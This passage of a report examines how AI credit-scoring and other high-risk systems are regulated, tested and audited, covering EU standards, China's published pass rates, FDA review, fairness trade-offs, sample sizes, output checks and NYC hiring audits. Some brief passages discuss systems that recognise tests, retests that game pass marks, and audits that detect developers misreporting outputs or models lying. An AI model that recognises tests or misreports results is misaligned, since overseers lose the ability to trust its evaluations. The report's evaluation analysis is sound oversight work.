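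EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything", which seems a bit strong. The standard supports Article 17, which requires written procedures for design, testing, data management and incident handling. It can help a lender organise its testing, but a lender would not find a maximum default rate in a management standard.

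The quality management duty may also matter little to our lender if the lender is a regulated bank. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution fulfils most of this duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents.

Standards that deal more directly with the tests are still in development. A draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for consultation in May 2026. A draft cybersecurity standard went out for consultation the same month, and its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, gives January 2027 as the publication date. If the standards don't arrive, the Commission may write common specifications, which have the same legal effect. It may also do so if the standards don't adequately address fundamental rights, as long as no suitable standard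 is in place or expected within a reasonable time.

When there are neither standards nor common specifications to follow, a provider of biometric systems must use an outside body for the assessment. A credit-scoring provider still assesses itself, but with less guidance, so a delay in the standards gives more freedom to the providers that already have the most.

How these standards are made is also disputed. They are technical in form, but a standard that fixed an acceptable difference in refusal rates between groups would settle a political question. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, held an inquiry into how open the process is, in which the European Commission pointed to its review of each finished standard. This apparently was not enough, as the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)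 reports a request on 27 November for greater openness.

### The Omnibus and systems already in use

In July 2026, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for systems on the Annex III list, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in products, to 2 August 2028.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the reasons for delaying the rules. Standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. Applying the rules on time would have raised companies' costs more than the legislators thought justified.

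The Commission originally proposed a more flexible timetable. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rules would have applied within six or 12 months of the Commission confirming that standards and other tools were available. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Companies now know when their duties begin, but those duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

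Article 111(2) exempts systems already in use until their design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, the exemption covers a system's whole type and model, so a single copy is enough to secure it. A company that lawfully sells one copy of its scoring software in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2032 without a conformity assessment.

This gives providers a reason to release early and then leave the design unchanged, even when an improvement would help applicants. It is also unclear whether a lender changes the design if it recalculates its weights every quarter but keeps the same inputs and method. I think a small adjustment probably doesn't count and a large one might, but the Omnibus has no rule for where the line falls.

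### The objection to self-assessment

The main criticism of the EU route is that it lets the provider interpret its own duties. Our lender decides whether its system is high-risk, which metric to use, what pass mark to set, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether its documentation proves compliance. Even an honest lender can misjudge these things, because the staff who overlooked a problem when they designed the formula may overlook it again when they assess it. A lender that sets itself a strict pass mark also has to wait longer for the same CE marking than a competitor that sets a lax one.

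Defenders of the rules reply that the provider is not the final judge. It must keep the documentation for ten years and give the authorities what they need to verify compliance, including the AI system's logs if the provider controls them. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. National market surveillance authorities can investigate the provider and order it to act. Under Article 99, breaching a provider's main duties can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

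That seems a good answer for some breaches. If our lender has no test reports, or its declared accuracy doesn't match its own logs, an inspector can prove the breach from the file. A lax pass mark is harder to punish, because the authority would have to show that 8 defaults in 100 was not "appropriate", and neither the Act nor the first standard contains a number to compare it with.

The reply also depends on authorities inspecting enough systems to find faults, and delays in setting up those authorities were one of the reasons for the Omnibus. The EU's AI Office has gained powers to request information, carry out inspections and impose fines, but mainly over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. According to Cuatrecasas, those powers exclude systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules, so our lender would answer to a national authority.

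With an outside assessor, a second organisation would examine the system, and could refuse to approve it, before anyone applies for a loan. This wouldn't solve every problem, because under Annex VII the provider can usually choose its notified body, and that body would also have to decide what "appropriate" means.

### China's published pass rates

China does publish the numbers, at least for generative AI. Since 2023, companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the internet regulator and assess their security. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. Its tests of a model's answers are these:

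| Questions | Minimum in the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last two tests complement each other because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the questions it should refuse but fail on those it should answer, where it may refuse at most 15 of a sample of 300. The standard also sets pass marks for training data. For example, reviewers must read a random sample of at least 4,000 items and find at least 96 per cent acceptable.

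Because these limits are public, anyone can ask why 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 are tolerable, whereas outsiders can't question a threshold in a European provider's private file. But the provider can run the assessment itself, and people or software still have to decide which answers are acceptable. The listed risks include discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights, but the first category is content that violates "core socialist values", so a precise pass mark can serve censorship as easily as safety.

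The standard also wouldn't help the refused applicant, because it tests generated content and a formula that produces a score of 340 doesn't generate any. Even if the lender used a chatbot to explain the refusal, the chatbot could pass every test and still give her the wrong reason.

### Outside review of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, decides whether a medical device that needs its review may go on sale, based on evidence the manufacturer submits. This includes devices that use AI.

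The most common route is to compare the new device with a predicate, a similar device that is already legally on the market. The manufacturer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent, meaning that it has the same intended use, is at least as safe and effective, and has no differences in technology that raise new kinds of safety question. If lending worked this way, our lender would have to show that its new formula was no worse than one that a regulator had already cleared. This is easier than defending a figure such as 4 in 100 from first principles, but a weakness in the older system could carry over to the new one.

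A device without a suitable predicate needs other evidence, often from a clinical trial. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting the image. Its developer set the pass marks before testing it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. The software had to exceed 85 per cent sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and 82.5 per cent specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears). It achieved 87.2 per cent sensitivity and 90.7 per cent specificity. Because the pass marks applied to one device and one disease, the FDA could use specific numbers without needing a general rule to suit every product.

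The agency can also approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Under a similar scheme, our lender could get permission to retrain its formula every quarter, provided each version kept defaults below 4 in 100 on a fixed set of old loans. If a version failed, the lender would have to keep using the previous one.

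The AI Act has a comparable rule for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider planned in the original assessment and described in its documentation don't count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment. For a credit-scoring system, though, only the provider has to approve the plan.

### Frontier models in the United States

The United States has no comparable published test for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says that an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and no pass condition was public then.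 A developer might know what the government wants to see, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model released after the 30 days passed any test.

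## Setting a release condition and showing that it is met

Nobody can test a system for "an appropriate level of accuracy" until someone, usually the provider, decides what to measure, which cases to use, how many cases are enough and how good the result must be. Each of these decisions can turn a fail into a pass, so the provider should make them all before it sees any results.

### From a legal norm to something measurable

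*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that "accuracy" in the AI Act means how well a system performs its intended task, which is broader than the statistical measure of the same name, the share of predictions that are correct. The difference matters when one outcome is rare. A news report described a skin cancer app as 99.8 per cent accurate, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Our lender has a milder version of this problem. If 5 in 100 applicants would default, a system that approved everyone would be 95 per cent accurate by the statistical measure.

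A drafter can avoid this by starting from the harm and finding a number that rises as the harm gets worse. For the lender, this gives two numbers: the share of approved borrowers who default and the share of good payers it refuses. A single accuracy figure treats a default and the refusal of a good payer as equally bad. The lender could give one kind of error more weight, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that doing so assumes the two harms can be traded against each other. In medicine, that could mean weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of the health service.

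Discrimination is harder to translate into a release condition. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) observes that the Act mentions discriminatory impacts but names no measure of fairness. US employment law does have a numerical threshold, the four-fifths rule, which Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. European law is vaguer. In one case the CJEU asked whether a rule affected a "considerably higher percentage" of women than men, but did not specify the percentage.

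Once the provider has a measure, it can write the condition so that software can apply it. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) uses a measure, a comparison, a threshold and an instruction to record a failure, send a warning or halt the release. Our lender's condition would be "default rate among approved borrowers, at most, 4 per cent, halt". If the instruction were only to record or warn, this would not be a release condition, because the system would be released even if it failed.

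### Choosing the cases

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three requirements for drawing conclusions from a test. There must be enough cases, they must resemble the cases the system will meet in use, and a pass must not depend on those particular cases. (A system that can recognise a test would fail the last requirement.)

Our lender only sees repayments from people it approved, so its test cases don't resemble the full range of applicants, and it can't test a new formula on the kind it used to refuse. It could approve a random sample of applicants below 400 for a few months and see who repays, which would cost money. It could also find out from a credit agency whether refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere, which would be cheaper but less reliable.

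The cases should also be independent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of several skin images from one patient, which it may be better to keep together in either the training data or the test data. Similarly, a lender learns less from three loans to one borrower than from three loans to three borrowers. Small groups also need attention, because a provider can match the test data to the population on sex, age and ethnicity separately and still include hardly any older women from a particular minority.

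### When fairness measures conflict

Suppose the lender compares two groups of 1,000 applicants and knows who would repay. In group A 200 would default, and in group B 400 would. In both groups the system refuses 75 per cent of the future defaulters and 12.5 per cent of the good payers, so its error rates are equal. But 60 per cent of its refusals are correct in group A and 80 per cent in group B. A refused applicant from group A can therefore complain that her refusal is twice as likely to be wrong as a refusal in group B.

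The lender could make its refusals equally reliable by being stricter with group B:

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equally reliable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default / would repay | 200 / 800 | 400 / 600 | 400 / 600 |
| Defaulters refused | 150 (75%) | 300 (75%) | 360 (90%) |
| Good payers refused | 100 (12.5%) | 75 (12.5%) | 240 (40%) |
| Refusals that are correct | 150 of 250 (60%) | 300 of 375 (80%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
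| Approval rate | 75% | 62.5% | 40% |

Now a good payer from group B is more than three times as likely to be refused as one from group A. Better programming cannot remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these figures:

share of good payers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group who would default, v is the share of refusals that are correct, and c is the share of defaulters refused. The first factor is 0.25 for group A and 0.67 for group B. If v and c are the same in both groups, the share of good payers refused must differ, unless every refusal is correct or the lender refuses no defaulters.

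Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both were right, but the software could not have satisfied both sides because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

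Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They require a given score to correspond to the same probability of the outcome in each group, and people with the same outcome to have the same average score in each group. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (the p in the equation). They can approximately hold only if one of those two situations approximately holds.

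*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reconciles the two demands by applying them to separate outputs, so that the scores are calibrated and the decisions made from them have equal error rates. That could satisfy a regulator who cares about the scores, but the conflict in the table remains because both complaints there are about the refusal itself. One can also dispute the base rates. Kirat and colleagues note that crime data often record arrests, and so depend on where and whom the police arrest. Default rates could have a similar problem if a lender had charged one group higher interest, making that group's loans harder to repay.

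Adding more measures doesn't establish that a system is fair. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) finds that no more than three of seven common measures can hold together. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, because whenever the groups' data differ, some further criterion fails. Their theorem counts every difference in the data as a possible violation, even those nobody would object to, so it is a better argument for deciding which harms matter than for giving up on criteria.

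Somebody therefore has to choose the measure, and the choice is a moral one. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates (here, equal shares of good payers refused) as a measure of fairness. It also points out that reoffending differs far more between men and women than between any races, so anyone who adopts a measure with race in mind will soon have to deal with sex too. If the provider chooses, it can pick the measure that its system already passes. In the table, the version with equal error rates would satisfy a four-fifths rule for approvals, since 62.5 is 83 per cent of 75, while the version with equally reliable refusals would fail at 53 per cent. A legislator who cares which version applicants get should name the measure in the rule.

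*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) describes one such choice. Anterior's software helps US health insurers decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. The company chose to compare how often the software disagreed with trained nurses in each demographic group, rather than require equal approval rates, because medical need differs by age and sex. That is a sensible reason, but the comparison would not reveal any bias the nurses share with the software.

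### Setting the pass mark

The AI Act supplies no number, so *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a way to derive one that an auditor can follow:

pass mark = the larger of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose our lender claims that 95 per cent of its decisions stay the same after a small typing error. With a tolerance of 3 points and a floor of 90, its pass mark is 92. A competitor that claims only 91, with the same tolerance and floor, has a pass mark of 90, so a provider can get an easier test by claiming less. The floor limits this advantage, but where no benchmark or standard exists, the provider also has to propose the floor.

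Another option is to compare the system with people, though this leaves open whether to use the average person or the best. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the system's role matters. Software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up should do better than the dermatologist, while software that adds a check for people who would otherwise see only a general practitioner could be useful with a lower score.

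The pass mark for a difference between groups is the largest gap the drafter will tolerate. Before the analysis, Anterior set its limit at 5 percentage points in either direction. A comparison passed only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) lay within that limit.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the lender checks 300 scores against the applicants' original documents and finds no errors in the data. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The lender can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

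If n test cases produce no errors, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit p on the error rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n. Supporting a limit of 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If only 50 of those cases came from applicants under 25, the lender could conclude only that the error rate for that group is probably below 6 per cent.

*CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many cases are needed to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that a failure rate is below 5 per cent. The number rises with each failure, from 45 cases with none to 77 with one and 105 with two.

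Our lender expects some defaults, so its limit of 4 in 100 needs more careful wording. If 3 of 100 borrowers default, the observed rate is 3 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about 7.6 per cent. If 36 of 1,200 default, the observed rate is the same, but the upper confidence limit is just under 4 per cent. Both results pass if the rule uses only the observed rate, but only the larger test passes if it uses the upper confidence limit. Using the upper confidence limit is safer for the public because the provider has to pay for more testing to remove the doubt.

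Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Kaur considers a test of 520 cases and two systems, one that fails once in 1,000 cases and one that fails half as often. The first would produce a clean result about 59 per cent of the time and the second about 77 per cent, so a clean result hardly helps to tell them apart. A test designed to find the fault can do far better. In Kaur's illustration, one run of a procedure that exposes 90 per cent of unsafe systems and only 10 per cent of safe ones gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary cases. If our lender is worried that its software mixes up applicants' files, it should enter pairs of applicants with the same name and date of birth before it tests another thousand random files.

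#### Small groups

The four-fifths rule can be unreliable when the numbers are small. Kirat and colleagues compare a large firm that selects 3,200 of 10,000 women and 4,000 of 10,000 men with a small one that selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men. The large firm passes because the ratio of its selection rate for women to its rate for men is exactly 0.8. The small firm fails with a ratio of 0.75, although selecting one more woman would have made its rates equal. The federal guidelines allow for this by discounting differences that rest on small numbers.

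Statistical tests usually err in the other direction and miss real gaps. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, simulated a true gap of 5 percentage points in error rates. The test detected the gap 9 per cent of the time with 500 patients in each group and 73 per cent with 8,000. The median subgroup in the benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest had 30. Larger gaps are easier to find. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) detected a planted gap of 15 points in about 9 per cent of runs with 5 people in the group and 95 per cent with 120. Even a pronounced gap may be impossible to prove in a very small group, according to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025).

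A rule that passes a system unless somebody finds a significant gap will pass almost anything for the smallest groups. Anterior's rule instead puts the burden of proof on the provider. In its test of 7,166 cases, most comparisons fell within the 5-point limit, but the result for race and ethnicity was inconclusive because too few records stated them. To its credit, the company reported the result as inconclusive even though it was testing its own product. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* likewise recommends treating such a group as unresolved, and suggests collecting more data or examining the inputs and the decision procedure directly. A release condition should specify what happens when a result is inconclusive, because halting every release until the smallest group is large enough could mean never releasing anything.

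### Fixing the plan and counting the attempts

A provider that can retake a failed test may pass without improving its model. Suppose our lender uses a language model to draft its letters, and 90 per cent of 1,000 test letters must state the reasons correctly. A model that gets 88 per cent right in the long run has about a 2.6 per cent chance of passing. If the lender may run the test ten times on fresh samples and report the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.974¹⁰, or about 23 per cent.

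The lender should therefore record in advance the model version, the cases, the measure, the pass mark, the number of cases and the number of attempts. Kaur compares this to drug trials, where regulators began requiring registered plans and adequate samples after early approvals had relied on small trials that showed no visible harm.

A provider that finds a fault ought to fix it and test again, so a ban on second attempts would be too strict. But each new attempt should use new cases, because otherwise the provider can repair the system just for the cases it failed. The provider should also report the failures along with the pass. The standard of proof can also rise with the number of attempts. To keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5 per cent over ten attempts, the lender can allow 0.5 per cent for each. It then needs about 530 clean cases instead of 300 to support a limit of 1 per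 cent.

The same problem arises when a provider tests many settings and keeps the best. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tests all the candidate rules for deciding which AI answers can go out without human review together, and caps the probability of selecting a rule that breaks the error limit.

### Proving a property for every input

Testing covers only a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. Our lender, for example, proved that a higher income alone never lowers a score. The result still holds if the higher income also lowers the applicant's debt ratio, since a lower ratio raises the score further.

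A readable learned model can allow a similar proof. In an additive model, the lender checks that the curve for income never goes down. Model B from the discussion of attributions would fail this check because it gave fewer points for an income of 45 than for one of 40. For boosted trees, many training programs let the developer impose the condition before training, so the finished model always satisfies it. The proof is harder for neural networks because a verifier may have to consider which units switch on for each range of inputs, and in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each added unit.

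*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives a more basic reason why learned models are difficult to certify. The working group behind it included engineers from aircraft, rail and car companies, who are used to software that follows written instructions. A learned model's behaviour comes mostly from data, so there may be no written instruction to compare it with. An engineer can state exactly, and therefore prove, that a higher income never lowers a credit score, but nobody has an exact definition of "creditworthy" to use in a proof.

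### Checking each output

An output check runs on every result, so it doesn't depend on a sample. *interwhen* (2026) gives an example from a shop's written policy, which allows refunds for cancelled orders only to the original source of payment. The check compares the refund account with the account that paid and reports a mismatch. The developers also use Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify that the check's code matches the formal version of the rule.

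Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a language model that can produce any text, such a check can enforce a rule perfectly, blocking every forbidden output and passing every permitted one, only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. "The letter must state the debt ratio on file" meets that condition. No algorithm can decide for every statement whether it is true, or for every program what it will do when it runs. If a rule depends on either, a check that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

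The theorem doesn't show how often a check will make mistakes in practice. It also doesn't cover outputs of limited length, such as a two-page letter, because someone could in principle list every possible letter and mark the forbidden ones, though nobody could actually write that list for a rule against misleading applicants. Amer and colleagues advise drafters to express rules about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, and to specify the expected use and the kind of attacker the check must withstand.

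#### Rule checks for language models

Amazon Web Services sells a check of this kind for chatbots that answer questions about company policies. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first translates the written policy into logical rules, which an expert can correct. When the chatbot gives an answer, three language models separately translate it into logical claims. The check approves the answer only if the translations agree and a program called a solver finds that the claims follow from the rules.

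In one example, a pensioner asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot replies that it is not. Two Claude models judged the reply correct, but the solver found that she could get in for about $35.34 by first buying discounted credits.

The company reports "soundness" of 99.4 per cent in its main test, which consisted of 1,689 decisions. That figure counts wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, and there were 10 of them. As a share of the 558 decisions on bad answers, the error rate is 1.8 per cent, and as a share of the 179 approvals it is 5.6 per cent. A customer reading an approved answer would care most about the last figure. (The test ran each of 563 answers three times, so the decisions are not independent, and the researchers made the bad answers by altering good ones.)

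The check also approved only 14.9 per cent of the good answers. A single language model acting as judge approved 35.4 per cent of them, but also 6.3 per cent of the bad ones. An and colleagues defend the 14.9 per cent rate because an answer that fails can be revised or passed to a member of staff. That seems reasonable for a bank with enough staff to handle the answers passed to them.

Having a person correct the rules helped in a smaller test on an airline's refund policy. Wrong approvals fell from 2 of 18 bad answers to none, and approvals of good answers rose from 11 of 44 to 20. The reported soundness rose to 100 per cent, but with only 18 bad answers tested, the check could plausibly still approve up to about 15 per cent of bad answers.

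Other checks perform worse. *Can You Check That?* (2026) tested automatic checks on several computer network tasks and found that between 5.6 and 30 per cent of the outputs the checks accepted were wrong. Some of the checks caught invented names and missing clauses but did not establish that the output had the intended meaning.

#### Errors in the rules themselves

Many failures start when someone turns a written policy into code. In *NOMOS* (2026), a language model did this without verification, and 8 of its 14 rules for an airline and 3 of its 5 rules for a shop could never work. One of the shop's rules blocked every conversation.

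Human review helps less than one might expect. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to rules about who may use a computer system. On the hardest part, they were right 39 per cent of the time unaided and 93 per cent with a tool that described in plain language what the rules allowed. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a legal provision into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A difference reveals an error, but the test would miss a misreading repeated in both versions.

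Sometimes the policy is unclear. The airline in Amazon's test said that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but not whether this included people who took the delayed flight. Someone at the airline has to decide that before software can check it.

A correct rule can still give a wrong result if its data is wrong. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests an AI agent's actions against a policy with a computer-checked proof, but the guarantee holds only for the policy's formal rules and assumes that the trusted inputs are correct.

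### What a pass leaves open

Suppose a clerk typed our applicant's debt ratio as 45 when it was really 15, and the correct ratio would have got her the loan. The lender could still meet every condition described here. Her refusal doesn't affect its default rate, which is below 4 per cent and covers only people it approved. The proof about income still holds. Her refusal also passes the output check, because 45 is a possible debt ratio. Even if the system is certified, she still needs someone to look at her file.

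The lender may also have measured the wrong thing. Anterior's error rate weighs a wrongly approved treatment and an unnecessary referral for human review equally, although a patient waiting for surgery would mind the referral much more. Amer and colleagues warn that enforcing a rule perfectly doesn't show that it was the right rule. Our lender's limit on defaults has this weakness too, since a borrower who keeps up her payments by taking out a second loan elsewhere counts as a success.

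## Auditing a system from outside

Up to now the lender has written its own letters, chosen its own pass marks and run its own tests. An outside auditor can examine the letters and the test record, or run new tests.

Suppose a regulator collects all of last year's refusal letters and the auditor checks them for contradictions. Our applicant's letter says the lender would have approved her if her income had been €55,000 and everything else had stayed the same. If the lender refused somebody else with those figures, either the letter is false or the lender changed its formula in between. But the letters don't cover the people the lender approved, so the auditor can't use them to work out whether it refuses women more often than men. They also contain only the reasons the lender selected.

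The test record is better for that kind of question. It may show that the lender never compared women with men, or that it loosened its pass mark after a bad result. For credit scoring in the EU, though, the record is the lender's own assessment, and it won't include failed tests the lender deleted. Kroll and colleagues point out that even a program's automatic logs are ordinary files that someone can rewrite to show events that never happened.

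An auditor who runs new tests doesn't have to rely on the lender's account. Kroll and colleagues mention a 1991 study of car dealers, which found that women and minorities got worse prices than white men even when they used the same negotiating strategy. An auditor can test a lender in a similar way by submitting two files that differ in one respect, but this can miss unequal outcomes. Our lender's formula doesn't use sex, so changing the sex on a file doesn't change the decision, yet the formula will refuse more women if the women who apply have lower incomes. To discover that, the auditor needs the files of real applicants.

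### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to a system. This report adds the questions about the lender.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor submits | Does one missed payment turn this approval into a refusal? | Why it does |
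| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | How close was this refusal to an approval? | What the rest of the model computes |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Can one read an applicant's sex from the network's activations, though nobody entered it? | Were the loan records it learned from correct? |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results | Did the lender fail four tests before the one it reported? | Does the system in use match the documents? |

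The first three rows hardly differ for our lender's formula, because an auditor can work out the whole formula from the scores of four well-chosen files. The rows differ a lot for a neural network with hundreds of inputs. An auditor who sees only the network's outputs can prove that it fails by finding one file it gets wrong, but can't rule out failures on untested files.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. A white-box auditor can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If no classifier can do it, that is stronger evidence than a set of similar answers. (If one succeeds, the auditor still has to find out whether the chatbot uses the information.)

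Providers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work on the provider's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. They also want auditors to disclose their level of access, since a finding of no discrimination is much weaker evidence if the auditor saw only the system's outputs.

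Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. In their view, its advantages are that the evidence concerns the system itself and that the same method works on any kind of model. Documents, by contrast, can be complete and still describe a system the lender no longer uses.

Access is also only one of the things an auditor needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many layers of a model they could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. They tried three tasks:

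- Estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions, on small classifiers. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than access to internals.
- Detecting a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input, also on small classifiers. Here access to internals was decisive.
- Detecting lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, and further layers added little.

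The second task matters most for an adversarial audit. A lender could answer an auditor's query about a woman with the score of a similar man, which would make its outputs look fair. The first result is more encouraging, because a provider that refuses to open its model could still allow more queries, and for a fairness audit that may be the better option. However, the classifiers in the fairness task had only five inputs and were trained on artificial data, so the number of extra queries needed to make up for not having access to the model could be quite different for a real credit model.

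According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of the most capable models rarely, if ever, get access to training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how those models were trained and deployed.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first US laws to require outside audits of AI, and researchers have studied the results closely. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless those tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

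The auditor calculates the selection rate, or the share of people the tool selects, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Black women. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men, the rates are 30 and 40 per cent and the impact ratio for women is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 of the federal four-fifths guideline.

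The law sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes the 0.75 has complied and may keep using the tool. But a rejected candidate could cite the figure in a discrimination claim, so employers with poor results have good reason not to publish them.

For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor counts who scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

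#### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding every audit that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

The other 47 per cent offer limited reassurance, because 83 per cent of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 140 of 400 women (35 per cent), the ratio for women is 0.875. If another 100 applicants, whose sex nobody recorded, were all women, the ratio would fall to 0.70 if the tool had rejected them all (140 of 500) and rise to 1.2 if it had advanced them all.

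When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28 per cent.

The data may also have little to do with the employer. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates. When there are too few records, auditors may use "test data", which the law defines only as anything that isn't historical data. Sixteen per cent of the audit reports used test data, and in some of these the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such a test will tend to find equal treatment even if the tool is biased, because the scores didn't come from the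 tool.

#### Who complies, and who checks

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. Gerchick and colleagues report that they found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices. Of the impact ratios in those reports, 96 per cent were above 0.8. (This is compatible with the 53 per cent above, because one audit contains many ratios and needs only one low one to count.)

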